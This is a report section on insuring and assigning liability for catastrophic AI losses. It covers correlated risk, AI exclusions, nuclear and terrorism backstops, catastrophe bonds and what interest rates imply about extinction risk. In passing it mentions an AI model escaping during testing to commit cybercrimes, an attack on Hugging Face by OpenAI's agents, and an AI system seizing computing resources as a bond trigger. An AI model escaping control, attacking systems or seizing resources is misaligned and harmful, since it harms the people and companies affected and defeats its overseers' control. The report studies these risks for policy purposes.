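| One | $10 billion | $810 million |
| 100 on unrelated risks | $200 million | $26 million |
| 100 that fail together | $10 billion | $810 million |

Every policy in the table has the same size and expected loss, yet correlation makes the premium 31 times higher. The insurer could charge less by holding less capital, but then it might be unable to pay claims, and the judgment-proof problem would move from the developer to the insurer.

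Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that hits thousands of companies at once (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). If a faulty model cost 10,000 companies $5 million each, each claim would be a hundredth of the $500 million he considers manageable, but the total would be $50 billion.

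Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers the combined loss when an AI model fails at many insured companies at once. Insurers can cope with hurricanes, which also cause many claims at once, because a storm hits one region and its wind speed gives them a rough measure of the damage to expect. Leung and colleagues point out that an AI model can fail everywhere on the same day, without any outside event to measure.

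An AI catastrophe would bring claims on an insurer's life, property and business policies as well as its AI policies. It would also reduce the value of the shares and bonds the insurer had planned to sell to pay those claims.

Private insurers could cover only a small part of the largest losses. Trout estimates that a single AI developer could obtain at most $20 billion of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private insurance market but not exceed what it can bear. It calls anything much larger, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, nearly uninsurable.

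Twenty billion dollars is about 0.02% of the $99 trillion loss in the example release. At $10 million per life, it would compensate for 2,000 deaths. No group of investors has $99 trillion in capital to offer, and covering the whole loss at the same 8% would cost $7.9 trillion a year, almost eight times what society gains if the release goes well.

### What insurers exclude

Most business policies still don't mention AI. If an AI system causes harm that a policy covers, the insurer may have to pay even though it never charged for the risk. People in the industry call this silent cover. Aon says silent cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, gave the same figure in a July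 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry replied that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new policies (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026)).

Many insurers are preparing to end silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The exclusions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. The broadest form excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. A narrower form excludes only advertising injury, and another applies to harm that appears after a contractor has finished a job.

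Because the broadest form uses the words "arising out of", a contractor who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that project, even if people did all the other work. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further by excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone might be enough to remove cover.

A widely repeated figure is that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article by the law firm Hunton, describes them all as exclusions from general liability policies. The figure comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records in 49 states and the District of Columbia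 up to 31 July. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, but they covered several kinds of policy. An insurer that files the same exclusion in 30 states presumably adds 30 records, so the figure doesn't give the number of insurers or clients affected.

An insurer may also file an exclusion without using it. AIG, one of the largest US insurers, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion, and Hunton describes the rollout so far as limited. Still, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions by April 2026, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Insurers could therefore withdraw cover quickly after a bad year. ISO is also considering exclusions for AI agents, which act on their own rather than only producing text or images. In October 2026, the insurance broker Marsh told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and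 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

Exclusions may be hard to apply in the cases most important to this report. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that an insurer may be unable to prove that a criminal used AI to write the malware behind an attack. Such disputes would delay payments to victims without making anyone safer.

### What insurers sell

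Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Public documents gave some indication of an insurer's position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, excluded it in 20%, and were silent or ambiguous in the rest. The 53% is an upper bound on real cover, because the study counted what insurers advertise, not what their contracts oblige them to pay.

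Insurers do not always offer the most cover for the most common threats. Follow-up work on 3,054 recorded AI incidents found that seven insurance products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers seem to prefer losses they can define and measure, which is reasonable for a business but suggests they may be reluctant to cover catastrophes.

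Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that covers a measurable AI risk. The insurer and the client agree on how accurate a model should be, and the policy pays if the model falls below that level. A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the limit is $50 million. Among newer specialists, AIUC also offers up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million. Testudo began selling AI liability insurance in January 2026.

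If each death is valued at $10 million, a $50 million policy pays for five deaths. Smaller claims may not be covered either. Hunton found that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose behaviour the policyholder can't explain. Anthropic tells its investors that developers cannot fully control what their models do, so an exclusion for unexplained behaviour could remove much of the coverage a frontier developer needs.

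The largest policy reported for a frontier developer is OpenAI's, at up to $300 million. The figure comes from a Financial Times article of 8 October 2025, which cited people familiar with the policy. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that these sources disagreed about the amount, so $300 million is the top of a disputed range, and it may be out of date. Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

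The National Law Review reported that Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This may be partly legal caution, like the prospectus's other warnings, and Testudo gains if buyers think cover is scarce. But Trout's upper limit and the small policies on sale support the claim that cover is limited.

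*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on incident data, safety standards and models of large losses. Policies that large would help cover a serious cyberattack or a faulty product. But AIUC's July report put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, five times Trout's limit for one developer.

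### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer loses money when its clients have accidents, so it has a reason to prevent them. American fire insurers founded the association behind many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced how manufacturers design cars. If AI insurers did something similar, the accidents a small policy prevented could matter more than the money it paid out.

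Insurance can also make clients less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's framework examines when the insurer's efforts to reduce harm outweigh this effect. He starts with the client's situation before it buys insurance. Where liability already works well, insurance can't improve on it, so insurance can reduce harm only where something has made the client too careless.

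One such problem is that a firm may be judgment-proof. For example, a firm might have $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Halving that risk would cut society's expected losses by $50 million a year but the firm's by only $5 million, because the firm can't lose more than its $1 billion. The table shows whether the firm would pay for either of two yearly precautions, each of which would halve the risk, assuming the insurer charges only the expected loss.

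| | Firm's saving from halving the risk | Buys a $20 million precaution? | Buys a $4 million precaution? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $5 million | No | Yes |
| Full cover, premium falls if the firm is safer | $50 million | Yes | Yes |
| Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No | No |

Insurance makes this firm much safer if the insurer can observe its precautions and reward them. If the insurer can't, the firm takes less care than it would without insurance. Insurers can also require precautions before they sell a policy, inspect the client, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to pay if the client breaks the policy's terms.

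The firm would not choose to buy full cover, because it would pay a premium of $100 million a year to avoid only $10 million in expected losses. Governments therefore have to make such insurance compulsory. Trout cites research in which an insurance requirement improved results in oil drilling, though a leaking well is much easier to inspect than an AI model.

Trout lists other problems that insurers could reduce. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with rivals who can copy it, so developers fund too little of it. An insurer that covers several developers gains from fewer accidents at each of them, so it has more reason to fund the research. It also has more reason to prevent an accident at one company that would damage the whole industry's reputation. Young companies with confident founders tend to neglect rare disasters, while insurers must by law hold capital against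 them. And if developers expect a government rescue after a disaster, a premium makes them pay for some of the risk beforehand.

Insurers are less useful for discouraging AI developers from racing to release first. A premium that accurately reflects the risk does not reduce the reward for being first. At most, an insurer can refuse to cover developers who fall below a minimum standard, which prevents the worst shortcuts.

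The potential benefit also depends on who gets hurt. Companies already lose sales over some dangerous products because customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but outsiders have no such influence. Trout therefore expects insurance to reduce harm most for rare, very large accidents that hurt people who are not customers. In 2025 he gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a milder version.

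### How much insurers would have at stake

Insurers would have so little at stake in the very largest losses that they would have less reason to demand expensive precautions than the developer has to take them. In the example release, suppose insurers cover $20 billion and the developer has $1.1 trillion at stake, including its share of the gain. Halving the 1% risk would save the insurers $100 million in expected claims, but it would be worth $5.5 billion to the developer and $500 billion to society.

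This comparison assumes that everyone agrees on the risk. If insurers thought the risk was more than 55 times as high as the developer did, they would want more precautions than the developer, even with only $20 billion at stake. This would happen, for example, if insurers put the risk at 1% and the developer put it below about 0.018%. Differences this large are plausible, since AI experts disagree by even more. Insurers also gain nothing from an early release, which may make them better judges of when a system is ready.

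Insurers have no financial reason to prevent extinction, because they would never pay a claim for it. If two AI systems were equally likely to cause smaller accidents, a premium based on expected claims would be the same for both, even if one had a 1% risk of causing extinction and the other had none. Like Weil's charge on smaller accidents, insurance can reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions that prevent those accidents also help to prevent extinction.

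### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers began selling narrow policies for cyber losses, another fast-changing digital risk, in the late 1990s. Over the following years, they removed these losses from ordinary policies and built a separate market worth billions of dollars in yearly premiums. This process took about 20 years, according to CSIS, and insurers didn't have enough claims to set prices well until the large data breaches between 2013 and 2017.

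The cyber insurance market grew without making clients much safer, according to a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed clients for ransoms paid to hackers, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

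CSIS largely accepts this account and blames missing information. Insurers could not see inside their clients' systems, did not pool data on incidents, and never agreed on standards that auditors could check clients against. CSIS therefore recommends creating a national database of AI incidents and licensing organisations to verify companies' safety claims. It mainly worries that uninsured businesses will adopt AI too slowly, but the same information would help insurers recognise dangerous clients.

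*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives a more positive account of cyber insurance in recent years. Cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as two-factor authentication. Cyber insurance is also profitable, so insurers must be setting roughly the right prices overall. Even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations can discourage excessive activity, though it gives the company no reason to operate more safely.

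Trout also describes insurers making things worse. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report might help victims prove negligence. This lowered the insurer's costs but kept the client from learning how to prevent the next attack. He proposes requiring disclosure and making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, so that they gain nothing by hiding evidence of carelessness.

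A similar problem could affect the White House accord on AI safety. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover lawsuits against a company's directors if someone had reported a safety problem internally under the accord. That might make directors act on such reports, but it might also make them discourage staff from writing anything down.

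On balance, the record of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that AI insurers will regulate well without help. Cyber insurers had thousands of claims to learn from and still took two decades. AI insurers can test a model directly and fairly cheaply if they have access to it, which Trout considers an important advantage. But the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly assess the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict who can use them.

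### Pricing a disaster before it happens

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put the figure at one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was much closer. This suggests that people with money at stake can make better estimates than officials, even with little data.

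Insurers' success with nuclear reactors may not carry over to an AI catastrophe. With 100 reactors running, their estimate implied one serious incident about every four years, often enough for them to correct a bad estimate from experience. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.1%, insurers would have nothing to check their estimate against for centuries, and the technology would have changed completely by then.

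Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI safer but that the market won't achieve this by itself. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He rejects a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits because it would mostly cover everyday losses that the market already discourages.

He would also forbid them to meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives. A captive leaves the risk with the parent, and the captive's managers are unlikely to stop a release that the parent wants.

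Trout now works for AIUC, which would probably benefit from compulsory insurance, although he finished the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. His case for a narrow requirement is persuasive for accidents that cost up to about $20 billion. If a government required much more cover than insurers could supply, it would effectively ban deployment.

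## Industry pools, state guarantees and capital markets

Governments have dealt with losses too large for insurers by making companies in an industry cover each other's losses and by promising public money. Some researchers now want to add investors who already take on hurricane and earthquake risk. All of these arrangements can raise more money than a single insurer, but not all of them make companies more careful.

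### How American reactor owners cover each other

In the 1950s, many people thought that private companies would build nuclear plants only if the law limited their liability. Congress did so in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which also guarantees victims compensation up to the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these sums for one accident at a large reactor:

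| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site insurance | Private insurers, for premiums paid in advance | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, for an overall cap of about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

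In August 2026, the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, gave the same amounts for site insurance and for each reactor's payment. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the pool could take more than six years to pay in full. Owners must show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner doesn't pay, the government can pay on its behalf and claim its property.

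Owners accept liability for all the public's claims, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to prove carelessness or work out which supplier was at fault.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This was about half of the site insurance then available. No accident has drawn on the industry pool.

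### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims have a secure source of money and get paid faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

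Both sides have a point, but splitting payments equally among reactors also weakens an owner's reason to be careful, as the cap does. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10 billion in other assets causes $16 billion of damage. Without the Act, it could lose all $10 billion. Under the Act, it owes the pool at most $166 million, about 1% of the damage, and the owner of a reactor that had no accident owes the same amount. The company would still lose its reactor, which is a strong reason to avoid accidents, but that loss doesn't depend on how many people live nearby.

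*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the system has earned the government modest net revenue. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, because a promise to help after a huge accident costs the government nothing until one happens.

The pool does give owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes a case in which a company's managers ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then sent the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

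### Trout's version for AI

Trout would make the developers of the most advanced models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He wants this liability to have three features:

- It would be strict, as it is for reactor owners after a severe release of radiation.
- It would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that used the model. Insurers could then commit more money to one policy, without worrying about claims for the same disaster on many others.
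- It would be limited, because premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive.

Developers would also have to buy insurance. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and paying a premium would make them face someone else's estimate before release. Trout acknowledged in 2025 that compulsory cover for catastrophes would be the largest change from current practice.

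He doesn't specify the limit, but he thinks raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. That isn't a good argument for a cap when developers should do less, as with the example release at a 2% risk. He also wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay, but Anthropic's cash, investments and new funding now exceed $200 billion. If a cap did limit the $1 trillion firm in the earlier example to a loss of $0.2 trillion, the firm's cut-off risk would rise from 9% to 33%.

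The nuclear comparison is useful because both industries have a few large operators, rare disasters and too few past claims for insurers to set prices from. Nuclear insurers therefore send engineers to inspect plants, and AI insurers would have to examine models similarly. Companies within each industry also share a reputation, so they have an interest in preventing each other's disasters.

An AI industry pool would be harder to fund than the nuclear one. Private insurers could cover perhaps $20 billion of a $200 billion loss. If five developers shared the rest, each would owe $36 billion, more than 200 times what a reactor owner owes per reactor. A disaster that led governments to shut down advanced AI would also destroy much of the value of every company in the pool just as the payments came due. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, most reactors kept running.

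Reactors also need a licence, which the NRC can suspend if the owner lacks cover, but no such licence exists for AI models. A reactor accident does most of its damage within a region, while a stolen or published model can cause harm anywhere, long after its developer has lost control of it.

An article in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability, under which leading AI firms would help pay for damage that one of them caused but could not cover. This would give them a reason to police each other, but it could also make racing more attractive. In the earlier example with a 90% chance that a rival goes ahead, the firm's cut-off was 22% if only the company at fault had to pay. If a rival's disaster would also cost the firm half its worth, the cut-off rises to 34%, because holding back protects less of its money. Shared liability therefore works best if members have the power to stop a reckless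 rival.

### Public money and the terrorism programme

A government can raise more money than any pool of companies. The United States government began backing terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct loss of life and property at about $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total cost to the economy at about $150 billion. Fear caused most of the difference. Insurers added to the economic harm by excluding terrorism from their policies, which halted building projects whose lenders required the cover.

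Congress created a federal backstop in November 2002 to keep terrorism insurance available and affordable, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. The government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year in total. It charges nothing upfront but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. The programme runs until the end of 2027, according to the Federal Register.

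In 2026 several groups called for something similar for AI. CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a layered backstop modelled on Price–Anderson and introduce it in stages. Hindustan Times reported in October that some industry officials had also asked for a government backstop for AI liability. Leung and colleagues think a programme modelled on terrorism insurance could cover larger losses than any other structure they compared, but that it has the weakest near-term political prospects because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

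In a large enough disaster, a government would almost certainly help victims and rescue essential companies, whatever it had promised. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that AI developers already benefit from this unwritten guarantee without paying for it. A written guarantee would let the government ask for something in return, such as better security or a fee.

### What a guarantee does to the firm's decision

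The table shows how different guarantees would affect the firm with $0.1 trillion to gain from the example release and $1 trillion to lose. In the last four rows, the government pays all the damages and the firm keeps its entire worth.

| Arrangement | Firm's cut-off risk |
| --- | --- |
| No guarantee | 9% |
| Free guarantee that saves half the firm's worth | 17% |
| Free guarantee that saves all of it | 100% |
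| Same guarantee for a flat fee of $50 billion | 50% |
| Same guarantee for a fee of $9.9 trillion × the risk | 1% |
| Same guarantee for a fee of $99 trillion × the risk | 0.1% |

A free guarantee removes the firm's reason to fear a catastrophe. A flat fee makes some releases unprofitable but gives the firm no reason to make a release safer. A fee that rises with the risk makes some releases unprofitable and also gives the firm a reason to make them safer.

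Charging the firm for the full $99 trillion loss would be too strict here, because it receives only a tenth of the benefit. Unless the government also rewarded it for the other nine-tenths, the firm would turn down releases with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, which society would want. Charging for a tenth of the loss would make the firm's cut-off 1%, the same as society's. At that risk, the fee would be $99 billion.

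This only works if the government knows the risk. If it estimated the risk at one-tenth of its true level, the firm would pay one-tenth of the proper fee and its cut-off would rise back to 9%, the same as with no guarantee.

### Setting the fee

Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because the fees depended only on a plant's maximum power. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. He proposes that AI developers pay for each large training run, with a fee based partly on a regular survey of experts about the chance of specific disasters. The experts would include the developers, because they know things that officials don't.

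To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An expert earns more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts put a risk above 1% when the group expected only 15% to do so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who don't share an opinion then tend to underestimate how common it is, so an honest answer has a good chance of being more common than predicted.

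A developer would still gain from a low estimate of its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded.

These precautions guard against dishonesty but not error. Experts who share a mistake can all earn their bonuses, because their survey answers are never compared with what happens. AI experts also disagree widely about the risk, and the fee for the example release would be 100 times higher at a 1% risk than at 0.01%. The fee must also reflect each developer's safeguards. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, but a fee based on that alone would have the same flaw as the nuclear fees.

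He would spend some of the money on safety research chosen by the developers, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add up the square roots of the contributions to a project, square the total, and top up the project's funding to that amount. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million in total, while a project with a single $4 million contribution would get no top-up.

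A government can charge a fee before any accident happens, whereas Weil's punitive damages require a smaller accident first. The fee can also cover the risk of extinction. For a one-in-a-million risk, it would be about $80 billion, or roughly $10 for everyone in the world. It would compensate people in advance only if the government were willing to send most of the money abroad.

### Catastrophe bonds

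Investors already cover some natural disasters through catastrophe bonds, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets and pay them interest every year. If a defined catastrophe happened before the bond matured, the money would go towards compensation. Otherwise the investors would get it back. Because the separate company would hold the money from the start, the developer's bankruptcy would not stop the payment.

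The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to catastrophes. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want another four to six times that amount, for total interest of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover between them. At $10 million per life, that would compensate for at most 50 deaths. A nuclear site gets $500 million of cover for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year, while the same cover would cost AI developers $50 million to $70 million a year. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still far less than private insurers might offer.

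The hardest part of the contract is the trigger, the event that releases the money:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court awards damages | Closely matches the developer's liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing computing resources | Pays quickly | May pay when little harm occurs, or fail to pay after a disaster |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set amount | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of others' mistakes |

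A bond could, for example, set money aside after a measurable event and release it once a court confirms liability. Leung and colleagues explain that AI catastrophe bonds don't exist yet because nobody has agreed on a measurable trigger. The length of an AI outage, for instance, may be a poor measure of what clients lost.

The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks. They like hurricane bonds partly because a storm rarely coincides with a stock-market crash. An AI catastrophe would probably cause one, so buyers would lose money on the bond just as their other investments fell. They could offset this by betting against technology shares, but that costs money.

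Investors, like insurers, would struggle to price the bonds because they lack data on past losses, according to another AI Frontiers article. The developer would also know far more about its model than the buyers. The proposal would address this by tying interest to an independent safety index, so that safer developers pay less. But the index would need the same tests and audits as an insurance policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore doubts that bonds can replace insurers' work, and notes that such bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

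Even a successful sale would reveal little about the risk. Investors who accepted 12% interest would be expecting to lose 4% a year if they wanted an extra return of twice the expected loss, but only 1.7% if they wanted six times the expected loss. According to the proposal, a failed sale would suggest that the danger is greater than developers assume, but it could equally mean that buyers found the trigger confusing.

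### What interest rates can reveal about extinction

No bond or insurance policy can pay its holder after extinction, so a contract that promised $1 million if humanity died out would be worthless today even if everyone thought extinction likely. Nobody can infer the probability of extinction from share prices either, because extinction would wipe out every investment at once, and fear of it gives investors no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation is therefore compatible with either a negligible or a substantial risk of extinction.

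Investors can still choose between spending now and saving for later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both extinction and very fast growth would make people save less. Savings are useless to people who expect to die, and less necessary for people who expect to be rich. Lenders would then demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. In the standard model, the real rate is

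r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the growth rate of consumption. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the rate is 3%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 4%. Growth of 10% a year, without any extinction risk, raises it to 11%.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong about it. The paper adds evidence from many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates, which supports the part of the argument about growth.

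A moderate chance of extinction, however, would barely show. In the same model, it raises the 30-year rate by only these amounts:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

A 20% chance of 10% growth for 30 years would have a similar effect, about 0.7 points when γ is 1. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't confidently expect AI to transform or end the world soon. They are not evidence against a 10% risk of extinction, because that risk would change rates by only 0.35 points, and rates often move that much for other reasons.

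The link between growth and interest rates is also less certain than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if growth means new and better products rather than more of the same, a dollar might buy more happiness in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and rates could fall. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds a reason for rates to rise that is unrelated to extinction. If the wealthy will control most AI labour, households will compete to be wealthy when it arrives, which could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

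People who fear extinction may not behave as the model assumes, either. Someone who sees a 20% chance of dying still has an 80% chance of having to repay a loan, and may sensibly plan for that. Investors who are sure the market underestimates the danger can borrow and spend more while they are alive, but they can never collect a large profit from being right. Investors usually correct market mistakes because they can get rich by spotting them, and that incentive is mostly missing here.

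Real yields on 30-year US government bonds rose from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to roughly 2.5% in late 2025. If fear of extinction had caused the entire increase, investors would have raised their estimate of the 30-year risk by about 26 percentage points. Government borrowing, central banks' sales of bonds and heavy investment in data centres are more ordinary explanations. No published study appears to have separated the effects of these causes on 2026 interest rates, so those rates don't provide a usable estimate of extinction risk.
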